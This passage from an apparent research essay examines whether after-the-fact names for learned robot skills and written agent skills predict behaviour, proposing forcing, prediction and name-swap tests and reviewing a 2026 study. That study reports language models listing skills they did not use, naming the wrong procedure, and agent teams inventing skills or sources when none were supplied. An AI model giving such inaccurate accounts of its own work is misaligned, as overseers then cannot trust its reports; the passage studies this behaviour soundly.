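Zhang, Wu and Han then show the labelled recordings to a language model as examples, and the model generates actions for 23 unfamiliar tasks. Adding the labels raised the success rate from 24.9 to 26.4 percent. This gain of 1.5 points is about as large as the variation they report for the full method (1.3 points). They do not report checking the labels' accuracy, and they do not report a comparison with shuffled labels, which would show whether the meaning of the words mattered.

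In all three cases, the label is based only on scenes in which the skill normally runs, so policies A and B from the worked example would get the same label.

### Forcing the skill where it should not apply

In a system like LISA, the probability of a behaviour B in a state s has two parts:

P(B | s) = Σ P(predictor chooses z | s) × P(B | z, s), summed over the codes z.

The word clouds show which codes the predictor chooses, but a skill's label describes what the policy does once it has the code. Like a gate, the predictor can hide a false label, and forcing the code bypasses the predictor.

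Garg and colleagues carried out part of this test. They switched off the predictor and gave the policy code 14 for whole episodes. The arm closed the drawer "with a high degree of success" from various starting states, but they give no success rate. This is better evidence than the word cloud, because they set the code themselves and watched the behaviour. But they don't describe choosing starting states that contradict the label. An episode in this environment lasts only 20 steps, so forcing the code replaced just two of the predictor's choices.

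In another experiment, Garg and colleagues chose the codes by hand from the word clouds. For "close drawer and turn faucet right", they ran code 14 for 20 steps and then code 2 for 20 steps. This worked in one example. In another, the arm closed the drawer but pulled it open again while trying to turn the faucet. Nobody could have predicted this from the words attached to code 2. Garg and colleagues explain that the skills depend on both the language and the course of the run, and that people can interpret only the language part.

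Forcing a code in states that its label excludes is still a proposal for these systems. With the drawer already closed, the tester would force code 14 and record whether the arm makes its usual closing movement. If it does, the skill pushes at the drawer whether or not the drawer is open. For the coffee robot, the tester would force the pouring code in all four combinations of cup and tray.

The tester should force other codes in the same scenes. If the arm pours no matter which code it receives, the scene controls the pouring rather than the code. But a forced code can create a combination of code and scene that never occurred in training, so a policy that stops may only be reacting to the unfamiliar combination, as in the tests that remove the cup.

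Testing LAST also requires running the same skill with several goals, because its policy receives the task's goal as well as the skill. Otherwise, an agent might pick up a potato because the goal mentions a potato, and the tester could mistake this for an effect of the skill. Grant and colleagues ran something close to a forced-code test when they inserted activations from one task into another, but they were not testing a condition named in a label.

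### Predicting behaviour from the label

None of the three naming studies reports testing whether its names predict behaviour in new scenes, so the following procedure is also a proposal.

The tester gives a judge (a person or a language model) the label and a description of an edited scene, and asks the judge to predict what the robot will do. Other judges get the same descriptions with a label from a different skill, or with a statement of the correlate, such as "pours when the tray is in place". The tester then compares the predictions with the actual runs.

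The counts for policies A, B and C are invented to show what each comparison contributes. The table gives the percentage of predictions that a judge who takes the label literally gets right across all four scenes. "Holds the pot still" is used as the label from another skill.

| Policy | "Pours when a cup is there" | "Pours when the tray is there" | "Pours when both are there" | "Holds the pot still" |
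|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.8 | 51.3 | 73.3 | 50.3 |
| B | 51.8 | 93.3 | 72.8 | 50.3 |
| C | 73.3 | 72.3 | 94.3 | 71.8 |

The three pouring labels give identical predictions in the two scenes that resemble the demonstrations, and each performs much better than the shuffled label, "holds the pot still". Only the edited scenes separate the cup from the tray.

The shuffled label matters more for policy C. The cup label scores 73.3 percent, barely more than the 71.8 percent for the label from another skill, because policy C rarely pours in any scene except one. A shuffled label also shows how much a judge can guess from common sense. A judge who reads that a robot is standing over a full cup with a pot in its hand may predict its behaviour correctly with any label.

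The scores depend on the mix of scenes. With nine ordinary scenes for every edited one, even a false label would look accurate, so the tester should also report results for each scene separately.

### Exchanging the names of two skills

The last test gives one skill another skill's name and checks whether behaviour follows the name or the content. Researchers have run this test on written skills, which are text files that a language agent can load. A typical file contains a name, a purpose, the conditions under which the skill applies, and a procedure.

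*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on 300 logic problems with invented words. A problem might ask whether Alex is loud, given a chain of rules that leads from one made-up category to the next. The correct chain has 2 to 10 steps, and three false trails lead towards the opposite answer. The skill, called "Forward Chaining", tells the model to apply each rule in one direction only. Every model answered every problem once without a skill and once under each of six conditions.

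| Condition | Name shown | Procedure supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Forward Chaining | Forward chaining |
| Paraphrase | Forward Chaining | The same procedure in other words |
| Misleading | Forward Chaining | The same, plus permission to apply rules backwards |
| Name swap | Contradiction Checking | Forward chaining |
| Content swap | Forward Chaining | Contradiction checking |
| Irrelevant | Problem Formalization | A complete procedure that doesn't apply to the task |

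In contradiction checking, a real skill from the same library, the model tries to derive the opposite of its answer. The next table shows each model's accuracy without a skill, in percent, and the change in percentage points under each condition. "DeepSeek" stands for smaller Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | No skill | Correct | Paraphrase | Misleading | Name swap | Content swap | Irrelevant |
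|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48 | −5 | −3 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57 | +17 | +14 | +15 | +16 | +1 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79 | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 47 | −1 | +2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | +5 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 68 | 0 | +4 | 0 | +1 | −4 | −10 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 71 | +3 | +5 | +2 | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 58 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94 | +2 | +2 | +3 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
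| GPT-5 nano | 86 | −1 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | −1 | −1 | −19 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | +49 | +47 | +46 | +43 | +7 | +2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29 | +52 | +56 | +50 | +50 | −1 | 0 |

For Qwen2.5 14B and the two GPT-5.4 models, behaviour clearly followed the content. They gained 16, 43 and 50 points from the forward-chaining procedure under the wrong name, almost as much as under the right one. When the wrong procedure had the right name, their scores changed by 1, 7 and −1 points.

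Comparing the answers problem by problem leads to the same conclusion. With the names swapped, GPT-5.4 mini corrected 155 answers that it had got wrong without a skill, and got 4 wrong that it had got right. With the contents swapped, the counts were 19 and 22, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.755). GPT-5.4 nano's counts with the contents swapped were 26 and 6 (p = 0.0005), so contradiction checking seems to have helped it slightly.

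The correct skill changed the other nine models' scores by at most 5 points, too little to show whether its effect depended on the name or the content. Accuracy also changed by at most 5 points in every condition when Hu and colleagues tested six of the models on 283 mathematics problems. Their conclusion that content matters more than the name therefore rests mainly on three models.

The two GPT-5.4 models also started well below the 50 percent that guessing would give. GPT-5.4 mini answered "False" to 123 of the 150 problems whose answer was "True". Hu and colleagues note that this is consistent with the models following the false trails but doesn't prove that they did. The skill may have helped so much because it steered the models away from the false trails in these particular problems.

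A model can also follow a procedure without following every line. GPT-5 mini's result fell by 19 points when the procedure allowed it to apply rules backwards, but every other model stayed within 4 points of its result with the correct procedure.

### Changed answers and claimed use

Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. Swapping the contents turned 42 of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers right and 46 of its right answers wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore also report reliance, the share of problems on which the answer with the skill differs from the answer without it.

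A model can show reliance without using the skill, because any extra text can change an uncertain answer. The correct procedure changed 29 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's answers, but the irrelevant one changed 44 percent. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 56 and 10 percent, so its response was much more specific to the correct procedure. The irrelevant skill serves the same purpose here as the red cup in a removal test. Hu and colleagues warn that models scoring near chance may react to small changes in the prompt.

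After each answer, the model had to list the skills it had used. When given the correct skill, the models listed it 97 to 100 percent of the time, although having it changed between 1 and 56 percent of their answers. When the contents were swapped, GPT-5.4 mini listed "Forward Chaining" every time, even though the text under that name described a different procedure. Qwen2.5 14B never listed the irrelevant skill, even though it had changed 31 percent of the model's answers.

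Another language model did no better when it read the skill and the written reasoning and judged whether the procedure had affected the answer. The answer had changed in 31 percent of the cases where the model judged that the procedure had affected it, compared with 34 percent of all cases. Someone who names a robot's skill from ordinary recordings has a similar problem, because they also lack a matching run in which something is different.

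An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the skill. On 200 easier problems, eight of the models answered everything correctly both with and without it. Whenever one of these models listed the skill as used, Hu and colleagues counted that as a false claim. But a model could follow the written procedure when it has one and reach the same answer another way when it doesn't, much as policy D pours if either the cup or the tray is there.

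In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the logic problems to teams of agents and asked which skills the team had used and where those skills came from. Even when nobody had supplied a skill, the teams named a skill or a source in 59 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model.

### How far written skills resemble learned ones

Like a learned skill, a written skill is reusable and has a name separate from its content. But a language agent reads the name and the procedure together, so it can follow the procedure when the two disagree. The policy in LISA does not receive the names, so swapping the names of codes 14 and 2 would not change the movements that code 14 produces. The result of the swap would therefore be known before the test was run.

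Swapping skill labels becomes informative when a planner chooses among learned skills by name. A tester could swap two names in the planner's list and see whether the planner keeps choosing by name after the robot does the wrong thing. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the label is an input, so swapping two labels amounts to changing the instruction.

Experimenters can also remove a written skill cleanly by deleting its text, whereas deleting a skill from a network's weights may damage other skills. But the agent may already know the procedure without the text. Forward chaining is a standard method, and Hu and colleagues point out that their test can't rule out that the agent had already learned an equivalent procedure.

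In the irrelevant condition, the agent receives a procedure that doesn't fit the problem, so this condition comes closest to forcing a skill where it shouldn't apply. It changed 1 percent of GPT-5 mini's answers and between 10 and 44 percent of the other models'. These changes don't show that the agents carried out the inapplicable procedure. To find out whether they did, a tester would have to look for a step that only this procedure contains.

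These results show that a skill's name can fail to match its content in language agents. They can't show how often the names of robot skills are wrong. Also, all twelve models were small or medium-sized, and each answered every problem only once per condition.

### "Every label is a summary"

One could object that this treats labels given after training too harshly, because all labels are partly post hoc. Every label, including the instructions that people write for demonstrations, summarises behaviour that somebody has already observed.

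Some systems blur the distinction between labels attached after training and labels used during it. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) uses demonstrations of which only 10 percent have written descriptions. Its method alternates between cutting the demonstrations into segments, generating the missing descriptions, and training a policy that receives the descriptions as input. Most of the labels therefore come after the behaviour but are still used in training.

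Whether a label is true doesn't depend on when it was attached. Policy A responds to the cup even if nobody names the skill until a year after training. The VLAs that Fang and colleagues tested had learned from written instructions, but they usually carried out the old task when the instruction named a new one. A label's origin does affect how it can be tested. If the label is an input, an experimenter can change it and watch the robot, but if it exists only in someone's notes, the experimenter can only test the predictions that follow from it.

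Those predictions have to concern changes the label's author hadn't seen. Someone who has watched the robot pour onto an empty tray can easily write a label that fits, and repeating the same scene would only confirm that they had described it correctly. The tester could show the author half the edited scenes and keep the rest for the test. If the author has seen the empty tray, for example, the test could use a cup on the bare counter or a cup a few centimetres to one side of the spout.

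Sometimes no short label will pass the test. A single code may cover several behaviours, especially when the training objective rewards using few skills. A label based on the most common behaviour will then fail in scenes where the code produces a different one. The tester can give the code a separate label for each kind of scene or leave it unlabelled.
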